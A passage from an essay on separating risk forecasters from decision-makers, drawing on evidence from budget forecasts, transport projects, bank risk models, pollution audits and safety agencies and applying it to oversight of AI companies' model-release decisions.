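The EU then made independent checks much more common through reforms that took effect by 2013. *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (Cronin and McQuinn, 2020) examined the forecasts that 23 member states made from 2013 to 2018 and found the opposite bias. On average, governments forecast growth of 2.12% for the current year, and actual growth was 2.38%. For the following year, they forecast 2.36%, and actual growth was 2.69%.

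Cronin and McQuinn suggest that closer scrutiny may have pushed governments from optimism into pessimism. They also point out that Europe was recovering from a slump, when forecasters tend to be too pessimistic. The recovery seems the more likely explanation, because the European Commission's forecasts were slightly more pessimistic than the governments'. The study covers six years of recovery and cannot show how the reformed system would behave in a boom. It also did not compare countries with and without independent bodies, so it is weak evidence that such bodies fail.

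Other research summarised by Cronin and McQuinn is divided. Debrun and Kinda (2017) associated fiscal councils with less bias, while Beetsma and colleagues (2019) found no meaningful effect on errors in growth forecasts. Jankovics and Sherwood (2017) found less optimism but no greater accuracy. They also reported that an independent body produced the economic forecast in only five of the 19 euro countries. In the rest, the ministry wrote the forecast and the council assessed and endorsed it. This is more like an outside reviewer checking a company's risk report than a full transfer of the forecasting role.

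Giving the forecasting job to an international agency, which does not face a country's voters, may reduce election-year optimism but not remove it. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, studied deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that governments' forecasts were more optimistic in election years. Forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were also more optimistic in those years, but to a lesser extent.

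Merola and Pérez attribute this to the agencies' dependence on governments for information. A ministry knows about planned tax changes and the latest spending figures, so an agency that ignored the ministry's forecast would lose that information. But the forecast also contains political bias, which the agency cannot fully separate from the information. Governments can also discuss an agency's forecast with its staff before publication.

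Late in the year, governments' estimates for the current year became more accurate than the agencies', which showed the advantage of inside information. Merola and Pérez conclude that national independent bodies may be better than international ones because they may have better access to such information. An outside reviewer that has to rely on an AI company's own account of its tests is in much the same position as the agencies.

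### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain transferred its official economic and budget forecasts to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010. The OBR produces them twice a year, according to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). It also checks the Treasury's estimates of what new measures will cost and judges whether the government is on course to meet its budget targets. The chancellor, Britain's finance minister, sets those targets and decides on taxes and spending. The chancellor also appoints the OBR's chair, but needs the consent of a committee of MPs.

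The split has not made the forecasts reliably accurate. The 2026 evaluation examined three forecasts for the financial year 2024–25, made in July 2020, March 2023 and March 2024. Sledge (2026), in *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*, reported that the OBR had underestimated borrowing by around £60 billion across successive forecasts. The OBR attributes much of the differences to unexpected shocks, particularly the 2022 rise in energy prices.

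That shock was already two years old by March 2024, yet ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026) describes very large differences between that month's forecast and the result. Part of the problem was missing information, as the OBR reported in October 2024 that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets when it prepared the March forecast. The OBR has also made honest errors of optimism, notably by expecting for years that productivity growth would recover.

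Governments can also exploit the instructions an independent forecaster must follow. Frankel gives the example of American politicians who passed tax cuts with expiry dates while openly intending to extend them, which forced the Congressional Budget Office to forecast only a limited loss of revenue. For more than a decade, British governments planned rises in fuel duty and then cancelled them. The OBR has to base its forecasts on stated policy, so each time it had to include the revenue from the planned rise.

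Outsiders gained early access to an OBR report in November 2025, and the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) records that the office had already been criticised for its forecasts and its supposed power. In September 2026 the committee's MPs told policymakers to stop blaming the OBR for difficult decisions, according to Investment Week's *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat* (2026). The OBR kept its role and published the forecast for the October Budget under a new chair, Jonathan Haskel.

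In that forecast, the government's margin for meeting its main budget rule fell by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion (Investment Week, *Budget 26*, 2026). The OBR's summary, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026), calls the margin small relative to the risks around the forecast.

The argument about the OBR centres on the small margins by which governments meet their budget rule. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that Britain's budget policy has been worse since 2010 because the rule depends on a five-year forecast. The margin swings with each revision, and governments respond by repeatedly starting and stopping public investment, which is easier to cut than running costs. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, blames governments for leaving themselves "razor-thin margins".

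Both complaints describe the same weakness. A chancellor who cannot change the forecast can still adjust policy until it only just meets the fiscal rule. A wider margin or a less sensitive rule would help, but the allocator decides whether to adopt either, however good the forecaster is. Still, the OBR has ended the easiest form of shading. Freedman (2026), in *The icebergs ahead*, calls its forecast the one part of a budget that governments can't control.

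### Costs and passengers on transport projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, led the best-known studies of forecasts by project promoters. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. They compared each project's estimated cost at the time of the decision to build with its final cost, adjusted for inflation. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

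*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), by the same researchers, covered 210 projects. Rail lines attracted about half the passengers forecast. If a typical line costs 45% more than planned and carries half as many people, the cost per passenger is nearly three times what was planned. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%, but the errors went in both directions, and traffic was on average slightly higher than forecast.

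Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that the cost estimates were largely deceptive. Honest technical errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, and should shrink as methods improve. Innocent optimism should fade as professionals see one project after another exceed its budget. The remaining explanation is that promoters understate costs because projects that look cheap win approval. American transit forecasters interviewed by the planning scholar Martin Wachs described pressure to produce the numbers their employers wanted, which supported this explanation.

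Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reply that many overruns reflect changes to the project after the first estimate. For example, planners may add a station to a railway at a town's request, so the final cost includes work that the estimate did not cover.

In 2013, Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau offered another explanation for cost overruns, one that does not assume deception or optimism. Suppose ten rail lines would each cost $100 million. Honest forecasters estimate five of them at $80 million and five at $120 million, so their average estimate is right. If the government approves only the lines estimated below $100 million, it builds five, and each costs 25% more than its estimate.

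Selection of this kind could also affect AI releases. If companies release the models whose risk estimates come out low, those models will on average be more dangerous than estimated, even if every forecaster is honest, and separating the roles would not correct this. Selection probably doesn't explain all of the railway overruns, given what Wachs heard, but it does mean that an overrun alone doesn't prove a forecaster lied.

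### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's main remedy, reference class forecasting, works whichever explanation is right. It builds on work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and it starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the new one. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable projects, finds how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate accordingly.

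Britain's transport department adopted the method in 2004. Its guidance for rail called for adding 40% to an estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. The method was used early on for a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters' basic estimate was £255 million, which they had raised to about £320 million to allow for surprises. The method gave £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

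Choosing between those two figures means deciding how much risk to accept, so the choice belongs to the allocator. The percentages come from past projects, which an outsider can check without knowing much about trams. The method therefore limits how far a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can skew the forecast, even if the same organisation both forecasts and allocates.

Promoters can still argue for a favorable comparison group, or lower the unadjusted estimate because they know someone will raise it. The method also requires a record of comparable outcomes. AI companies have none for catastrophes, but they could compile one for smaller questions, such as how often safeguards that passed pre-release tests failed after release.

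## Risk estimates by banks, rating agencies, analysts and hired auditors

Banks estimate the risk of thousands of loans a year and learn fairly soon which borrowers defaulted. Regulators also change the rules for some loans before others. Researchers can therefore compare estimates of the same risk made by people with different stakes in the answer, a comparison that budget forecasts and rail projects seldom allow. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers went further and assigned pollution auditors to factories at random.

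### How a lower estimate saves a bank money

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Regulators make it fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders take the first losses. Capital is an expensive way to fund a loan, so banks usually prefer to use less of it.

Under international rules agreed in 1988, known as Basel I, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, no matter how creditworthy the company was. From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks with approved models use their own estimates of the chance that a borrower would default within a year. The bank made the forecast, and a formula written by regulators turned it into a capital requirement.

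Suppose a company has a 0.54% chance of defaulting. The formula requires about €6.09 of capital per €100 lent. If the bank reports 0.38% instead, it needs only €5.19. On €10 billion of such loans, that difference of 0.16 percentage points frees €90 million of capital. The same reduction frees even more on loans to safer companies, because required capital rises fastest with default risk when that risk is low.

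### One borrower under two rules

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the gradual introduction of these rules in Germany. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new approach, and supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time. For several years, each of these banks had some loans whose estimates affected its capital requirement and others whose estimates did not. A company could borrow from two of these banks and fall under the new rules at one and the old rules at the other, though both had to estimate its chance of default in the next year.

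For the same company in the same year, banks' default estimates were 22% to 29% lower on loans where the estimate affected capital. Across all loans under the new rules from 2008 to 2012, banks estimated an average default rate of 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted. For loans still under the old rules, the same banks estimated 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted.

The understatement was worst for the loans that looked safest. The table divides the loans under the new rules into four equal-sized groups.

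| Bank's estimate of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital needed per €100, using the estimate | Capital needed per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By a rough calculation, if the formula had used actual defaults, the banks would have had to hold 76% more capital against the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of €34.7 billion.

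Risk estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital and at banks that depended more on lending for their income. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even on loans to the same company in the same year. The people who set the interest rates seem to have known about risks that the official estimates left out.

Supervisors had examined these models before approving them, and the banks had to show that they had used each one for at least three years. The approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. They ranked the risks well but underestimated their level, so a supervisor who tested only the ranking would have found nothing wrong.

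Behn and colleagues found that much of the understatement came from loans made after the reform. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules began to apply to them, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. One innocent explanation is that the bank with the most optimistic view of a company offers the best terms and wins its business. This explanation resembles the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau described for rail lines, but it does not easily account for the higher interest rates. The study does not settle whether the reform did more harm than good, since the banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

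### Trading losses when capital is short

Banks must also hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. Each bank reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger figure, so every bank with an accurate model should average 0.63 breaches (days when its loss exceeds the figure) in a quarter with 63 trading days.

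*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the expected number, but the average was only 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. Because the crisis surprised nearly everyone, the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and removed the effect of each quarter's market conditions. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

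A bank in trouble might have a worse model. Begley and colleagues tested this using the regulatory penalties for breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty. From the fifth, it faces closer supervision and usually a higher capital requirement. A bank just below this threshold therefore has a strong reason to avoid another breach, while a bank just above it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Their models may have been somewhat worse, but a small difference in quality seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

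The penalty is also weaker than it looks. The capital requirement starts at three times the reported value-at-risk, measured over ten days, and rises to four times after ten breaches in a year. If an accurate estimate is $100 million, a bank that reports it needs $300 million of capital. A bank that reports $70 million instead needs $210 million, or $280 million if regulators later apply the maximum penalty. Understating risk by more than a quarter therefore saves capital even at the maximum multiplier, unless regulators take other action.

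Breaches can also result from bad luck, which makes a harsher automatic penalty hard to justify. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* describes one increase in the multiplier. Bankers blamed market swings caused by tariffs, and people familiar with the bank stressed that the increase was automatic.

The link between low capital and understated risk was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, so banks' risk estimates were least reliable when regulators most needed them. An AI company that is running out of money, or losing ground to a rival, may be similarly prone to understate the risks of a model that is ready for release.

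### Floors and outside checks on bank models

Regulators let banks keep their models but limited how much the models could lower their capital requirements. The 2017 agreement that completed the Basel III rules raised the minimum probability of default that banks could assume for each borrower and added a minimum for each bank's total capital requirement.

The minimum estimate for a company is 0.05%, which would have made little difference to the safest group of German loans, where the average estimate was already 0.06%. The minimum for the total is stricter, because a bank's models cannot reduce its capital requirement below 72.5% of the amount under the standard rules. A bank with only unsecured company loans, for which the standard requirement is €8 per €100 of loans, would need at least €5.80 per €100. That is close to the €6.10 that actual defaults in the safest group would have required.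 This kind of floor limits the damage from a biased estimate without anyone having to prove the bias, but a bank whose loans really are very safe must hold more capital than their risk justifies.

Supervisors also checked the models more thoroughly. In 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB) began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. In 2021 it reported that the review had increased risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate capital requirements, by about 12% for the models it covered. Independent validation can therefore change banks' risk estimates, but it requires a lot of skilled labour and access to the banks' data.

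More sophisticated rules do not always make banks' risk reports more accurate. Sizova found that after American regulators changed their rules to capture trading risk more fully, banks reported less risk and understated it more often. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to whatever model applied. For example, a bank could lend more to the kinds of borrower whose risk the official model underestimates.

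### A second signature inside the bank

Incentives can affect a loan officer's judgement as well as the numbers in an official report. Cole, Kanz and Klapper found that experienced loan officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky when their pay scheme was more permissive. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* examined a bank that had changed some officers' incentives. Defaults on those officers' loans were 28% higher, and their risk assessments did not help predict which loans would default.

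Many banks deal with this by requiring a second employee, with different incentives, to approve a loan. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, measured the effect at a major European bank that rewarded loan officers for the volume of lending and risk managers for keeping risk down. The bank required a risk manager's approval only for mortgage applications whose risk, judged on hard information, was above a sharp cut-off. Berg could therefore compare very similar applications that did and did not need the second approval, both just on either side of the cut-off and before and after the bank moved it. Among 75,000 applications from 2008 to 2011, the risk manager's involvement reduced the default rate by more than half.

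Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church, who argues against making a candidate a saint. The advocate knows no more than the people proposing the candidate but has different incentives. The Church rarely rejects a candidate, because the prospect of a challenge makes the proposers careful. If banks work the same way, the number of rejections is a poor measure of a reviewer's value. An AI release committee that has never refused a model may be useless, or it may have discouraged the company's teams from proposing dangerous ones.

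The result is more encouraging for separation inside one company than Prendergast's theory of yes-men would suggest, probably because the bank rewarded its two employees differently.

Berg's estimate applies mainly to loans near the cut-off at one bank. A lower default rate also does not by itself show that the bank made better decisions, since it could have avoided all defaults by refusing every application.

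The comparison would also be misleading if officers could alter applications to get them past the approval cutoff. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that officers whose pay depended on volume, and whose bank approved loans on hard information alone, changed the data and tried again until a loan passed. Loans that needed more attempts were more likely to default. A record of every attempt would help an outsider detect this, and would also help detect an AI company rerunning a safety test until its model passes.

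### Officers who know a successor will read the file

A loan officer who reports that a borrower is in trouble may also be admitting a mistake. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a bank that regularly moved its officers to new borrowers, usually after about three years. As an officer's transfer approached, the officer's reports on the borrower contained more bad news and became more accurate. The researchers attribute this to officers' careers suffering less when they report bad news themselves than when a successor discovers it. The bank also relied more on the reports in its lending decisions as the transfer approached.

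The forecaster in this case still worked for the allocator and had a reputation to protect, but now someone who wasn't responsible for the original loan would soon examine the file. An AI company could copy this cheaply by passing each model's risk assessment to a new analyst after a fixed period.

However, *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that rotation can harm performance when the important information is soft, meaning that nobody else can verify it. If a loan goes bad after a rotation, the bank cannot tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame, so both have less reason to work hard. Some of a safety analyst's knowledge of an AI model is probably soft too, such as a feeling that it behaves oddly during long tasks. Rotation should work better if analysts keep test records that their successors can check.

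### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and investors decide whether to buy. The forecaster and the decision-maker are already different organisations, but somebody has to pay the forecaster, and for decades investors did. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

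*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did during the four years when only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so it cannot easily explain why S&P caught up. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that created a stronger conflict of interest, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

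*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that these higher ratings were better. An agency with a contract may get more private information from the issuer. After the change, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to those paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits.

Both findings could be true, since an agency can learn more from a client and also favour it. Better information might explain why ratings rose for weaker issuers, which outsiders probably knew least about. It does not explain as easily why ratings rose where the agency expected higher fees.

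Investors who buy ratings also have a stake in them, because those who already own a bond benefit from a high rating. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the client's position biased participants' ratings, though the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

Agencies can also reduce the conflict internally. Griffin and Tang (2011), as summarised in the Gujarat study by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams at one agency that judged the same complex bundles of debt. The surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that assigned the ratings, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

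### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire certified auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, which decides on any penalty. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

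Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

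- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these spot checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

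The researchers also arranged independent readings at factories under the old system to measure how often auditors there were wrong. The results for airborne particles show the difference clearly.

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by independent checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particle limit, while the independent checks found that 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%.

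Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories that had neither chosen nor paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

The factories also responded to the more honest reports. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator, as the allocator, was much more likely to act on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

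The reforms were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. Without spot checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency would still win business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus worked, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. A scheme that paid AI evaluators from a common fund without checking their work would therefore copy only part of what succeeded in Gujarat.

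The trial also lasted only two years, and the people doing the spot checks might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. Perhaps the most important limit on applying the trial to AI is that an outside reviewer cannot check a catastrophe estimate against a second measurement. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a factory's waste water again, and an outside reviewer can rerun an AI company's safety test in the same way.

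### Stock analysts after the 2003 settlement

Analysts at investment banks advise investors whether to buy or sell a company's shares. In the 1990s, the banks also earned large fees from many of the same companies for selling new shares and arranging mergers, and analysts' pay often depended partly on this business. Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, published emails in which analysts privately ridiculed shares they were recommending.

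In 2003, ten large banks agreed with American regulators to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate research from investment banking. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or decide which companies they covered, and analysts could no longer help win banking business. The banks also had to give their customers independent research for five years.

Recommendations became much less optimistic. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman, 2006) found that "buy" recommendations fell from 74% of the total in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while "sell" recommendations rose from 2% to 17%. However, most of this change came before the settlement. By then, share prices had collapsed, and a 2002 rule had made firms publish how many of their recommendations were positive.

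*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) makes a better comparison, between banks that signed the settlement and banks that faced only the industry's general rules. Analysts at both had tended to favour their own bank's clients. After the settlement, this bias fell substantially at the banks that had signed it and remained strong at the others. The settlement also punished and embarrassed the banks that signed it, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from separating the roles.

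There is also evidence of a drawback. Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that analysts were no longer more likely to issue optimistic recommendations on the stocks of their own bank's clients, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Recommendations as a whole became less informative.

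Part of this may be a side effect of greater honesty, because each criticism was bound to reveal less once analysts could criticise companies more freely. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an expert's most informative message is the one the expert least wants to send. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found a similar pattern when they compared investment banks with independent research firms from 1996 to mid-2003. The independent firms' "buy" recommendations earned investors about 8 percentage points a year more than the banks' did, but the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations were the better guide, by about 4.5 points. Investors learned a lot when a bank declined to praise a company, because the bank had every reason to praise it.

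That does not explain why recommendations became less informative overall. Analysts may have lost useful contact with bankers who knew the companies well. This would fit Dessein's warning that taking a decision away from an expert with a stake in it can waste what the expert knows. Research departments also lost some of the banking revenue that had paid for their work. But many firms replaced a five-point rating scale with a three-point one at about the same time, and a coarser scale conveys less even if analysts know just as much.

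## Safety agencies before and after their roles were split

Governments have also reorganised their own safety agencies, usually after an accident or a scandal. Before the change, the same agency often promoted an industry, estimated how dangerous it was, and decided what companies could do. Reformers have usually removed the job of promotion but left the other two together, so the best-known cases are weaker evidence about separating forecasting from allocation than they seem.

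### Nuclear power

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and licensed the plants. Its own staff and laboratories estimated the risk of an accident.

The conflict became obvious in 1971. Engineers had tested a small model of the emergency system meant to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks, and most of the water had escaped through the break. The model differed from a real reactor, so the tests settled little, but nobody had expected the result. According to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It also set temporary safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. At the time, power companies were pressing for faster licences,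 and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor.

The AEC took the danger into account, since its temporary rules limited how much heat a reactor could produce. It was also changing before Congress split it. In June 1971 it proposed cutting the radiation that plants could release by a factor of about 100, although it and most specialists thought critics had overstated the harm. That October a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told nuclear companies not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles.

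The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 replaced the Atomic Energy Commission and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*. Promotion and reactor research went to another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC still both estimated risks and issued licences.

The NRC was more willing than the AEC had been to question a reassuring forecast. In 1975 it published a study of reactor accidents, begun under the AEC, whose summary compared the danger to that of meteorites. Outside reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. The NRC describes that accident as proof that regulation needed new approaches.

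The NRC also continued to weigh safety against companies' costs. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and wanted it shut down by the end of the year, but the agency let it run into February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

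Since 2025 the government has brought the promotion and regulation of nuclear power closer together again. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) attributes the lack of new reactors to an "overly risk-averse culture" and sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules and that the president settles any disagreement. An Energy Department lawyer sits on a committee that proposes changes to the NRC and its rules. Three officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy.

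In October 2026 the NRC issued a rule that makes it easier to license a commercial reactor if the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised a demonstration version. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). When the NRC (2026) proposed the rule, an official promised to "build on that work, not repeat it".

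This arguably separates the forecaster from the allocator more clearly, because one body would supply much of the evidence and another would issue the licence. But the Energy Department also promotes nuclear power. *The deadline arrives* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the department's pilot programme aimed to get three test reactors running by July 4, 2026. Separating the roles does little good if the body that most wants approval does the forecasting.

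### Offshore drilling

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue, reviewed environmental risks and regulated safety. According to Safety and Health Magazine's *Blame to go around*, the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill found that this arrangement gave the agency a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

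Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, one assessment by the Minerals Management Service (MMS) put the most likely large spill at 4,600 barrels and expected most of the oil to disperse within ten days, as Juliet Eilperin reported in the Washington Post in May 2010. The agency exempted BP's well from a detailed environmental review. The well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 people and releasing several million barrels of oil. MMS may have estimated the most likely size honestly, but that figure was of little use in preparing for a much worse spill.

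The commission's leaders said that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, they also traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors. The agency's budget had stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to an account of the findings by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. KUNC (2011) quotes Bob Graham, one of the commission's leaders, as saying that regulators were "consistently outmatched". An independent safety office with too few experts might have missed the same dangers.

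The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010. The commission's leaders objected that leasing and safety enforcement still had the same boss, and in 2011 the department split them into separate bureaus. The leasing bureau kept environmental review, so the office that ran a lease sale still estimated the damage that drilling might do. The safety bureau's record was mixed. In 2016 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported that the bureau's latest restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement.

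In July 2026 the Department of the Interior merged the two bureaus again. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, but puts leasing, environmental review and safety enforcement under one director. The department argues that having two bureaus duplicated management, and that reviews had attributed the disaster mainly to companies' operational failures. The second argument is fair about the immediate causes, but it leaves out the commission's conclusions about the agency.

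Democrats and environmentalists say the merger reverses a key reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). But the idea of combining these functions is older. Carrigan notes in *Reform in Real Time* that before the spill, reformers had wanted to streamline the government's management of oil and gas, and possibly put all of it in one body.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly, but it has long let manufacturers do much of the checking. Some Boeing employees acted as the FAA's representatives while Boeing paid them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

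The 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. It also reported that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

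Better forecasting alone might not have prevented the second crash. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA left the planes flying while Boeing worked on the software. Spread over several decades, 15 crashes would mean one every two or three years, so officials may have thought they had time. Removing the FAA's duty to promote aviation would not have been enough either, because Congress had already removed it in 1996.

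A 2020 law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, strengthened the FAA's control over company representatives, and banned managers from interfering with them, but it did not end delegation. In 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' unit, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against its members.

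The FAA had also taken back the final inspection and certification of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and of each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This partly rejoins the roles, but the alternation could help the FAA judge the change. If inspectors consistently find more defects in the FAA's weeks than Boeing finds in its own, that would be a warning that Boeing may be missing some.

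### NASA and the space shuttle

At NASA, the forecasters and the allocators worked for the same organisation but disagreed widely about the risk of losing a shuttle. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

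Part of the gap may have come from confusing a forecast with a target. A NASA paper argued that, because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. Finance ministers who present an ambitious budget target as a forecast make a similar mistake.

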